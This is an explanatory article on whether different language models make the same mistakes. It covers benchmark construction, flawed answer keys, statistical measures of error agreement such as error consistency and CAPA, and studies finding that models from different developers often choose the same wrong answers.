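# Do different language models make the same mistakes? Studies of error agreement across architectures, developers and levels of accuracy

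## What is error agreement, and why compare models by their mistakes?

Error agreement is the extent to which two AI models make the same mistakes. Researchers study it mostly in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask two models the same questions and compare what each one got wrong.

Suppose that models A and B each answer 80 of 100 test questions correctly, so they tie on a leaderboard (a public ranking of models by test score). If they missed the same 20 questions, somebody who already uses A gains nothing by consulting B. They could instead have no mistakes in common, so that for every question, at least one of them is right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about two models with 50% accuracy, which can fail on completely different questions. If A's and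 B's mistakes are unrelated, B misses a fifth of the questions that A misses, the same rate as on the rest of the test, which is about 4 of the 20.

| A and B each score 80 out of 100 | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| They miss the same questions | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Their misses are unrelated (on average) | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| They have no miss in common | 60 | 40 | 0 |

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared image-recognition networks with people picture by picture because two systems can reach similar accuracy in quite different ways. They argued that only errors on the same inputs give any ground for thinking that the systems work alike. Systems that work alike should fail on the same inputs, but shared errors don't prove that they do, since two systems can also fail on the same inputs for different reasons or because the pictures are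 blurry.

With language models it also matters which wrong answer each one gives. If A and B both miss a question but answer it differently, a user who sees both answers knows that at least one is wrong. If they give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like evidence that the answer is right.

### Benchmarks and answer keys

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers give to many models to compare them. In a multiple-choice benchmark, each question has a few options, one of which should be right, and an answer key records which one. A model's accuracy is the share of questions on which its choice matches the key.

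Much of the work on error agreement relies on the MMLU benchmark, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students gathered its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. In the original procedure, the model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer.

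One of the sample questions asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The right answer is 76, but anyone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count the first number will get 75. That makes 75 a tempting wrong option, which test designers call a distractor, while 22 and 23 should tempt hardly anyone. Two models that both answer 75 may have nothing else in common, because it's an easy mistake to make. It's more reasonable to suspect a shared source for the mistake if both answer 22.

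By mid-2024 the best models all scored around 86 to 87% on MMLU, and *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly too easy for leading models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*, with 12,032 questions in 14 fields. The questions have 9.47 options on average, and 83% have ten, so guessing yields only a little more than 10%.

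How Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro matters for studies of shared mistakes. They first removed 5,886 questions from MMLU, keeping only those that at least half of eight small models got wrong. They then had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, write six more options for each question, raising the number from four to ten. So in a typical ten-option question, a language model wrote at least six of the nine wrong answers that other language models can choose.

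Answer keys contain mistakes too. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, and estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark is faulty. Sometimes the key marks the wrong option. Other questions have two right options or none, or make no sense without a text that is missing. In virology, the experts found errors in 57 of the 100 questions they checked. If the key is wrong and two good models both choose the correct option, a study of error agreement will count them as having made the same mistake. The problem grows as models improve. If a model scores 90% on MMLU, faulty questions could account for more than half of its recorded errors. For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues had experts remove such questions in two rounds of review, which should help, though they probably missed some.

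### What two models can have in common

Two models may share a developer, the company or group that built them, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta or Alibaba. A company's models probably learn from overlapping text, which the same teams have cleaned and filtered in similar ways. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most companies don't publish their training data.

Two models may also share a base model. In the first and by far the most expensive stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text that often runs to trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers then fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on much smaller datasets to make it follow instructions, hold a conversation or do well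 in some specialty. When a company publishes the weights of its model, anybody can fine-tune them and release the result under a new name.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) draws on a leaderboard of open models run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The leaderboard held more than 2,000 entries at the time, which the paper describes as a mixture of base models, often from the larger developers, and other people's adaptations of them. The paper's list includes both Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which Nvidia made by training Meta's model further. It would not be surprising if these two missed the same questions, even though they come from different developers.

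Finally, two models may share an architecture, which is the design of the network, not the weights it learns in training. Four kinds of architecture appear in the research on error agreement.

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network compares all the earlier tokens and draws information from the relevant ones. Gu and Dao (2023) point out in *Mamba* that attention doesn't compress the preceding text at all. Keeping all of the text available makes transformers effective, but the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A dense transformer uses every weight to process every token.

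A mixture-of-experts transformer keeps the attention layers but splits much of the rest of the network into parallel blocks, called experts. A small router sends each token to only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen2-57B-A14B, for example, has 57 billion weights but uses about 14 billion of them on any one token. This lets a developer build a much larger network without having to run all of it for every token.

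State-space models such as Mamba do not use attention. The network reads the text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state. At each token it updates the state *h* from the previous state and the new input *x*, *h*ₜ = *A h*ₜ₋₁ + *B x*ₜ, and then computes its output, *y*ₜ = *C h*ₜ. Earlier state-space models applied the same update to every token. Gu and Dao made *B*, *C* and the size of the update step depend on the token, so that the network can, for example, retain a name and ignore filler words. However, the network cannot recover information that the state has lost.

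RWKV is a modern version of the recurrent network, an older design that also carries a state from one token to the next. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the latest form in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*. Its state works rather like a lookup table of values stored under keys. Some earlier designs could only add new values or let old ones fade, until the stored values became mixed. RWKV-7 can replace part of the value under one key without changing the rest. The memory it uses and the time it takes per token stay constant however long the text grows, and unlike older recurrent networks, it can process many tokens in parallel during training.

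It's not obvious how these differences should affect a model's mistakes. A network that has to compress the text into a fixed-size state might well make mistakes that a transformer can avoid by looking back at the exact words. But benchmark questions are usually short, and all four kinds of network learn by predicting the next token in text that may come from much the same sources. If a false belief is common on the internet, changing the architecture doesn't remove it from the training data.

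Researchers often classify models by the architecture label that a leaderboard assigns to each entry, but these labels are rough. In the list that Kim and colleagues published, the label LlamaForCausalLM covers Meta's Llama models, but also Falcon3 models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both of which pretrained their own networks. The label Qwen2ForCausalLM covers dozens of entries whose names identify them as hobbyists' or small companies' versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so models with that label often share weights as well as a design. Related models can also have different labels, as Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and someone else's adaptation of it do.

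### Why independence matters

People consult a second model to check the first one's answers. Suppose again that models A and B each get 80 answers right, and that B checks A's answers by comparing them with its own. If both miss the same 20 questions and choose the same wrong options, the check catches none of A's mistakes. If their misses are unrelated, B answers about 16 of those 20 questions correctly and flags A's mistakes on them. But B also flags about 16 answers that A got right, so the user learns from a disagreement only that at least one of the two models is wrong.

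The benefit of voting also depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. Suppose three models each score 80 on the test, and the accepted answer is whichever one at least two of them choose. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of the three are right on about 90 questions in 100. If no two models ever miss the same question, the vote is always right, and if all three miss the same 20, the vote scores 80, no better than one model alone. But the figure of 90 assumes that every question is equally hard. On a real test, models tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, so even unrelated models will have some overlap in their mistakes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) bases its main objection to earlier studies on this point.

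Developers already use language models to grade other models' answers and to label the data that new models learn from. Goel and colleagues call both practices AI oversight. Human graders are slow and expensive, and as models improve, people find it harder to spot their mistakes. Since models tend to favor their own output, many researchers use a different model as the judge. In doing so, they assume that models with different data, architectures and developers make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues set out to test that assumption.

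The worry extends from pairs of models to whole markets. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, so they make the same decisions and fail in the same cases. The name comes from farming, where one pathogen can wipe out a crop if every field holds the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers firms that all use one algorithm to screen job applicants. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to different systems that share components, such as training data or a base model. An applicant wrongly rejected by one such system may be rejected by every employer, even if each bought its software from a different company.

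So the main question in this research is whether a common architecture, a common developer, or the accuracy of the two models best predicts that they will make the same mistakes. If architecture matters most, someone who wants a useful second opinion should pair a transformer with something like Mamba. If the developer matters most, buying from two companies should be enough. If accuracy matters most, and the best models make the same mistakes whoever built them and however they work, then a buyer can get variety only by accepting a worse model, and the problem will grow as models improve.

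The possible causes are hard to separate because a developer tends to stick with one architecture and reuse its data, and models that share a base model often have similar scores. Researchers therefore need pairs of models that match in one respect and differ in another. The Technology Innovation Institute has released both transformers and a Mamba-style model under the Falcon name, and the many adaptations of Llama and Qwen provide pairs with the same base weights but different developers. Pairs with different architectures but exactly the same training data are much rarer.

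## How is error agreement measured?

Measures of error agreement can give quite different impressions of the same two models. For example, models A and B answer the same 100 questions, each with four options. A gets 80 right and B gets 70. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and on 9 of those they choose the same wrong option.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 65 | 15 |
| A wrong | 5 | 15 (same wrong option on 9, different ones on 6) |

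### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two models choose the same option. A and B agree on the 65 questions both get right and the 9 where they make the same mistake, so their raw agreement is 74%.

Most of that agreement comes from the models' accuracy. Each question has only one right answer, so models that are usually right will usually agree. Two models that each score 95% agree on at least 90 questions in 100, even if they never miss the same one. Kim and colleagues calculated raw agreement for every pair among 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. The two models' accuracies, plus whether they had the same developer, explained 87% of the variation between pairs.

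The other measures try to remove this effect, either by leaving out the questions that a model got right or by subtracting the agreement expected between two unrelated models with the same accuracies.

### Both-wrong agreement rate

Kim and colleagues' main measure for multiple-choice questions is the both-wrong agreement rate. This is how often two models choose the same wrong answer, as a share of the questions they both get wrong. For A and B, it is 9 out of 15, or 60%.

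Some of these matches would happen by chance. A question with *k* options has *k* − 1 wrong ones. If two models each pick a wrong option at random and independently, they pick the same one with probability 1/(*k* − 1), which is 33% for four options and 11% for ten. If the questions have different numbers of options, the chance level is the average of 1/(*k* − 1) over all the questions. Kim and colleagues put it at 12.7% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options but some have fewer.

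Jo and colleagues rescale the rate so that 0 means chance and 1 means the models always match. The formula is (rate − chance)/(1 − chance), which for A and B is (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.40. The same 60% on ten-option questions would give 0.55, so the rescaled figure is better for comparing benchmarks.

The chance level of 1/(*k* − 1) assumes that all wrong options are equally popular, which is rarely true. In the MMLU question about how many numbers there are from 25 to 100, the wrong options were 75, 22 and 23. Suppose models that get it wrong choose 75 nine times in ten, and each of the others one time in twenty. Two unrelated models that both got it wrong would then match with probability 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815, far above the 0.33 that the formula gives. This sum of squares is smallest when all the wrong options are equally popular, so 1/(*k* − 1) is the lowest possible chance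 level as long as both models tend to choose the same wrong options. A and B could reach their 60% even if they were unrelated, provided that one wrong option on each question attracted about three-quarters of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Jo and colleagues respond to it with a null model (a set of assumptions about how independent models would answer) that includes item difficulty.

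The both-wrong agreement rate also doesn't measure how often the models fail together. If two models share only one miss and choose the same wrong option on it, their rate is 100%, even though they would work very well as a pair. Kim and colleagues therefore also report how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. For A and B that is 9 out of 35, or 26%.

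Accurate models have few misses in common, which makes the rate noisy for the models that people most want to compare. With 9 matches out of 15 shared misses, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 80%, so it almost includes the chance level. Leaderboards with thousands of questions largely solve this problem, but another remains because each pair of models has its own set of both-wrong questions. Two weak models both miss plenty of ordinary questions, while two strong models mainly both miss questions that are very hard, misleading or faulty, which may well have more tempting wrong options.

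### Error correlation

Error correlation shows whether two models fail on the same questions. For each model, write down a 1 for every question it misses and a 0 for every question it gets right. The error correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists, which statisticians call the phi coefficient when the lists contain only 0s and 1s. If the models have error rates *a* and *b*, and both are wrong on a share *w* of the questions, then

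error correlation = (*w* − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)).

If A's and B's misses were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of the questions. Both are actually wrong on 15%, which gives (0.15 − 0.06)/0.183 = 0.49. A value of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and 1 means the models miss exactly the same questions.

This measure is common in studies of models as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across 1,000 such items, the error correlation between two models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.39. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had newer models pick the better of two responses to a prompt. The mean error correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different developer.

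Hossain and colleagues also report that these three models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. For A and B, the multiple is 0.15/0.06 = 2.5. The multiple depends heavily on accuracy, so these figures don't show that the three newer models overlap about three times as much. A and B cannot both be wrong on more than 20 questions, so their multiple cannot exceed 20/6, or 3.3. Two models with error rates of 8%, about the level of those three, could reach 12.5.

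Error correlation doesn't depend on which wrong answers the models give. It would still be 0.49 if A and B had chosen the same option on all 15 of the questions they both missed, or on none of them. This doesn't matter in Hossain and colleagues' task, which has only two options, because two judges that are both wrong must have chosen the same response. (The both-wrong agreement rate is useless there, since it is always 100%.) But Kohli's task has three possible labels, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree.

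Mistakes in the answer key can also raise the correlation. Hossain and colleagues tested this by flipping between 1% and 10% of the labels at random. The mean correlation in their main panel, five small open models with two prompts each, stayed between 0.208 and 0.226. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so wrong labels turned some of their right answers into errors and some of their errors into right answers, and the effects largely cancelled. Wrong labels raise the correlation more when models are accurate. If two unrelated models were each right on 95% of two-option questions and the answer key were wrong on 5%, their measured error correlation would be about 0.45.

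### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with people. Its starting point is the share of questions on which two models are either both right or both wrong, whichever wrong answers they give. For A and B that is 65 + 15 questions, or 80%. Two unrelated models with the same accuracies would both be right on 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of the questions and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, which makes 62%. Error consistency is the excess over this expected figure, divided by the largest excess possible:

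(observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.47.

This is the formula for Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure how much two people agree when they sort things into categories. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and a negative value means the models tend to fail on different questions. In one of Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People had an average error consistency of 0.33 with one another, while ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, had 0.07 with people.

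Geirhos and colleagues rejected the Pearson correlation because earlier work had found it unsuitable as a measure of agreement. Kohli takes the opposite view. He argues that kappa mixes up how common errors are with how strongly they depend on each other, and that the correlation is what harms a majority vote. For right-or-wrong data this dispute matters less than it seems. Error consistency can also be written as

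2(*w* − *ab*) / (*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)),

so both measures start from the same quantity, the excess of common misses over chance, and differ only in what they divide it by. If the two models are equally accurate, the results are identical. Otherwise error consistency is somewhat closer to zero, as with 0.47 and 0.49 for A and B.

Both measures can mislead when the accuracies are far apart. If one model misses 5 questions in 100 and another misses 50, including all of those 5, the weaker model can't correct any of the stronger one's mistakes, because it is wrong whenever the stronger one is. Yet their error consistency is only 0.10 and their error correlation 0.23. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that a difference in accuracy limits how high error consistency can be. For A and B the maximum is 0.74, which they would reach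 if B missed all 20 of the questions that A misses. If one model is always right and the other isn't, error consistency is 0 whatever the other's accuracy.

To give a sense of scale, Klein and colleagues imagine that the second model copies the first one's result on some share of the questions and answers the rest independently. If the two are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share of copied results. The relation is less direct when their accuracies differ. A value of 0.47 for A and B corresponds to B copying 56% of A's results, or to A copying 43% of B's. These figures don't imply that either model actually copied the other.

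Klein and colleagues also warn that error consistency is noisy. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. With only 100 it should be roughly twice as wide, so A and B's 0.47 is compatible with anything from about 0.27 to 0.67. They recommend at least 1,000 questions and accuracies of around 75%, and certainly not above 90%, a limit that strong models will exceed on an easy benchmark.

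Goel and colleagues object to error consistency because it treats all wrong answers alike. They say that two models which are always wrong, but in different ways, have a perfect error consistency of 1. The value is actually undefined, because observed and expected agreement are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0, just as it does for two models that are always right. But their objection holds if both models get the same single question right out of 100 and choose different wrong options on the other 99. Observed agreement is then 1 and expected agreement is 0.01² + 0.99² ≈ 0.98, so error consistency is (1 − 0.98)/(1 − 0.98) = 1, even though the models never make the same mistake.

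### CAPA

Goel and colleagues propose an alternative, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as error consistency, but both inputs are different. The calculation is easiest to follow if each model gives one answer per question.

1. The observed agreement is the share of questions on which the models choose the same option. For A and B this is 0.74. It was 0.80 for error consistency, which also included the 6 questions on which they made different mistakes.
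2. The chance agreement has two parts. Unrelated models with these accuracies would both be right on 0.56 of the questions. They would both be wrong on 0.06, but would choose the same wrong option only a third of the time, which adds 0.02. The total is 0.58.
3. CAPA is the excess over chance, divided by the largest possible excess: (0.74 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.38.

If A and B had chosen the same option on all 15 of their common misses, CAPA would be 0.52, and if they had never done so, it would be 0.17. Error consistency is 0.47 in every case. For the two models that miss 99 questions in different ways, CAPA is −0.47. When a question has only two options, only one is wrong, so this simple version of CAPA equals error consistency. When models write their own answers, two unrelated models would almost never make the same mistake by chance, so Goel and colleagues leave shared mistakes out of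 the chance agreement. With multiple-choice questions, CAPA uses the 1/(*k* − 1) chance level, which assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen.

The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities models assign to the options. Goel and colleagues explain why with two pairs of models answering a two-option question. In the first pair, one model gives the options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and the other gives them 0.51 and 0.49, so they choose different answers even though they hardly differ. In the second pair, one model gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the other gives 0.51 and 0.49. They choose the same answer, although the first model is almost certain and the second is close to guessing.

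To take this into account, CAPA replaces the simple match with a sum. For each option, multiply the probability that one model gives it by the probability that the other gives it, then add up the results:

observed agreement on a question = *p*₁(option 1) × *p*₂(option 1) + *p*₁(option 2) × *p*₂(option 2) + …

The observed agreement is how often the two models would match if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The chance agreement uses the average probability that each model gives to the right option in place of its accuracy.

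This only partly solves the problem. The sum is 0.50 for the pair that hardly differ and 0.51 for the pair with very different confidence. The first pair no longer count as opposites under CAPA, but their score doesn't show that they are nearly identical either. This is because an uncertain model would often disagree with itself if it drew its answers at random. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA always stays below 1 and approaches it only as models become certain of their answers.

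CAPA can rate a model as less similar to itself than to another model. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with two options. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two questions, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is right on the first question and wrong on the second. Both models choose it both times, so their error consistency is 1, while their CAPA is 0.21. By the same formula, the second model's CAPA with itself is only 0.09.

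Confidence can also change the result for A and B considerably. Suppose they choose the same options as before, but give each chosen option a probability of 90% and divide the rest equally among the other three. CAPA falls from 0.38 to 0.24. At 70% it falls to 0.09. If more accurate models are also more confident, their CAPA will be higher even if their answers overlap no more than those of weaker models. Confidence probably doesn't fully explain Goel and colleagues' results, since they found similar trends with other measures. Still, it's worth calculating CAPA both with and without probabilities. For many proprietary models, only the version without probabilities is possible, because the developers don't release them.

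### Correlation of residuals

None of these measures works when models give ratings, since a rating is seldom right or wrong. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10, and rated 450 of the combinations by hand. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating to get a residual. If the human rating is 5, model A's is 7 and model B's is 8, the residuals are +2 and +3. The correlation between two models' residuals shows whether they overrate and underrate the same candidates. A constant bias, such as rating everybody two points too high, doesn't affect the correlation.

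The main difficulty is that both residuals are calculated from the same human rating. If the person was too harsh on a candidate, both models will seem to have been too generous. If A, B and the human rater all miss the candidate's true quality by independent random amounts of about the same size, the correlation between A's and B's residuals will be 0.5, even though the models' errors are unrelated. Models that hardly distinguish between candidates cause a similar problem. If A and B both rated every candidate 7, their residuals would be identical. Zero is therefore too low a baseline for chance agreement, and a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 is much weaker evidence of common mistakes than it would be with a reliable answer key. Kim and colleagues note that judgments of how well a résumé fits a job are subjective.

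### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| How often do two models give the same answer? | Raw agreement | 74% |
| When both are wrong, how often do they give the same wrong answer? | Both-wrong agreement rate | 60% (chance level 33%) |
| Do they fail on the same questions? | Error correlation | 0.49 |
| | Error consistency | 0.47 |
| Do they choose the same answers more often than their accuracies would produce? | CAPA, without probabilities | 0.38 |
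| Do they overrate and underrate the same cases? | Correlation of residuals | Requires ratings |

Figures from different measures are not comparable, even when papers describe them in the same words. Despite its title, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim and colleagues mainly reports both-wrong agreement rates for multiple-choice questions. Hossain and colleagues report correlations, as does Kohli. A both-wrong agreement rate of 0.6 on four-option questions may only reflect a few tempting wrong options, whereas an error correlation of 0.6 means that two models fail together far more often than they would by chance.

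The best measure depends on how the models will be used. For a majority vote between two options, error correlation is the natural measure, because two judges that are both wrong must vote the same way. With more options, someone who uses B to check A needs to know how often B is wrong when A is wrong (15 times out of 20) and how often B then gives the same wrong answer (9 times out of 15). Together, these rates determine how often B will confirm A's mistakes.

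## How often do different models give the same wrong answer?

Kim and colleagues found that when two language models on the HELM leaderboard both miss a four-option question, they choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Their leaderboard data include no models from after about the start of 2025. Studies from 2026 cover newer models, but they include fewer models or questions, and many use other measures.

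### Kim and colleagues' three datasets

The largest dataset comes from Hugging Face, whose leaderboard ran open models on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. Kim and colleagues started with the 500 most accurate of the leaderboard's 2,041 models and found usable answer records for 451. They kept every model from a major developer, but only the five most accurate from any individual who fine-tunes other people's models, so that no hobbyist could dominate the data. This left 349 models, or 60,726 pairs. Most of the models got between 35% and 60% of the questions right, so a typical pair can be compared on thousands of questions that both models got wrong.

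The HELM data cover 71 models from 15 companies on 14,042 four-option MMLU questions. They include proprietary models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro but exclude hobbyists' adaptations, so they better reflect the models a paying customer could choose from in late 2024.

Kim and colleagues built the third dataset themselves. They took job postings from Upwork, a freelance work site, and résumés from two existing collections, and used a clustering program to group similar texts. They drew 30 job descriptions and 60 résumés from three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting and finance). Twenty models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI rated all 1,800 combinations.

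### Agreement on the leaderboards

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | mostly ten | four |
| Mean both-wrong agreement rate | 42.3% | 60% |
| Chance level | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above chance | 100% | 97.5% |

The difference between the two leaderboards is smaller after adjusting for chance than in the raw rates. On a scale where 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means that the models always match, the mean is 0.34 for Hugging Face and 0.40 for HELM.

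The many adaptations of Qwen and Llama on the Hugging Face list explain little of its high rate. In Kim and colleagues' regression, an average pair of models with different developers and different architecture labels still has a rate of about 40%.

On HELM, about 62 pairs of models (2.5%) do not give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Many of these pairs may include OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored 29% on questions where guessing gives 25%. A model that mostly guesses will match the others only by luck. OLMo-7B belongs to 70 pairs, so it could account for nearly all the exceptions.

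On both leaderboards, an average pair of models from different developers gives the same wrong answer on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them misses. Comparing their answers would reveal a disagreement on the other three-quarters.

The résumé ratings are weaker evidence because noisy human ratings alone could produce a correlation of about 0.5 between two models' residuals. The average correlation for pairs of models from different companies is about 0.65.

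### The Google and Writer models

Some pairs agree far more often than average. When Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B are both wrong on a HELM question, they give the same answer 97% of the time. This is expected because Meta built the Vision model by adding image input to a text-only model.

Two models from different companies agree even more closely. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. They both missed about 22% of the test, or roughly 3,100 questions, and gave different wrong answers on only about four. Palmyra's accuracy was 78%, so Google's model missed practically every question that Palmyra missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two.

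Two separately trained networks seem unlikely to match this closely, since even Meta's two related models don't. The same weights listed under two names would produce this result, as would a mix-up in the leaderboard's records, but the answers alone don't show whether either happened. But a customer who had used one of these models to check the other would have caught almost none of its errors, and couldn't have predicted this from the companies' names.

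### Bradley's earlier study

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had already found that models' wrong answers coincide. Bradley first tested a single model, GPT-4o, on nine questions from a reading-comprehension test, without the passages they were about. GPT-4o answered each question 1,200 times, with the three answers in random order. On three of the nine questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It still had strong favorites when Bradley removed the question as well and asked it to pick an answer from the list.

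Bradley tested whether different models favor the same wrong answers, using MMLU-Pro answers that the benchmark's makers had published for 37 models. For each pair of models, he counted how often the two chose the same option on questions they both missed. He expressed the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above what random choices would give. The lowest z-score was 2.97 and the median was 13.15, so every pair agreed more often than expected by chance.

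A high z-score doesn't necessarily mean a large overlap, because the score also grows with the number of questions both models got wrong. The median pair had about 4,600 such questions, so an agreement rate of only 19% on them would produce a z-score of 13. Kim and colleagues later found a rate of 42% on the same benchmark. Bradley doesn't report agreement rates, and the model answers he used came from a different leaderboard, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

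All 37 models gave a wrong answer to the same 160 questions. If they had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of the models. The actual share choosing the most popular wrong option was spread about evenly across questions between 23% and 100%, which puts the average at around 60%.

On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. For six of these questions, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley regards the seven as exceptions, and they are a tiny part of the test. But they are also the questions on which the models agreed most, so how much faulty or misleading questions explain the rest of the agreement has to be tested separately.

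Llama-3-70B-Instruct was much less similar to all the other models, and Bradley suggests it as the best source of an independent second answer. Neither its base model nor its successor, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, showed this difference, so something unusual about how the leaderboard collected the model's answers seems at least as likely an explanation as real independence.

### Errors in forecasting

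Leaderboard questions have fixed options, including wrong ones chosen to be tempting, whereas forecasting questions have no such distractors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" answer to each of 568 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events.

A forecast's error is the probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a model gives an event a 70% chance, its error is −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. Across the 568 questions, the models' errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

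Some questions dated from as early as 2019, so the models may have learned the outcomes during training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% certain. Without them, the mean correlation was 0.78, almost the same as 0.77 for the full set.

Spiro's conclusion that the three models work as a single oracle with some noise is too strong. As with the résumé ratings, zero is the wrong baseline for the correlation, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. When something truly unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction. For comparison, Spiro gives correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from earlier literature rather than from people answering the same 568 questions.

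Still, a good part of the models' error was avoidable, at least for people who could follow the news while the questions were open. The Metaculus crowd had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model, Claude, at 0.161. All three models also leaned toward yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the correlation leaves out this shared lean.

The three models may have learned some of these mistakes from the human writing they were all trained on. On technology questions, they overestimated the chance of a yes by 25 percentage points on average. Metaculus forecasters had overestimated it by the same amount before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, though that figure comes from only 16 questions. Across all five topics Spiro examined, human bias from that period had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' bias, but with only five data points, the resemblance could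 be chance.

The study has other limits. Spiro used one prompt for the main results and collected the forecasts in 2025, after many of the events had happened. The paper is from 2026, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both date from 2024, so it doesn't extend the evidence to newer models.

### GPT-4.1 and Claude on GPQA

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three later Anthropic models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. All four answered 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each. Students on a university course had already asked GPT-4.1 each question 50 times in each run. Ding asked each Claude model ten times and, for all four models, counted the most frequent answer as the model's choice.

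Ding's chance level is better than the usual one in three because it accounts for models favoring some of the letters A to D regardless of the options' content. GPT-4.1, for instance, chose D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. Two models that both rarely choose D will match by chance more than one time in three when they are both wrong. Ding therefore computed a permutation baseline by shuffling each model's wrong answers across questions, which preserves its mix of letters, and counting the matches that remained.

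| GPT-4.1 compared with | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Rate | Permutation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The results for Haiku and Sonnet are very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.003 and 0.005), but the result for Opus could be (*p* = 0.07). On the questions where the models made the same mistake, GPT-4.1 repeated its answer in about 85% of samples and the Claude models repeated theirs in about 78%, so asking either developer's model again would rarely have exposed the error.

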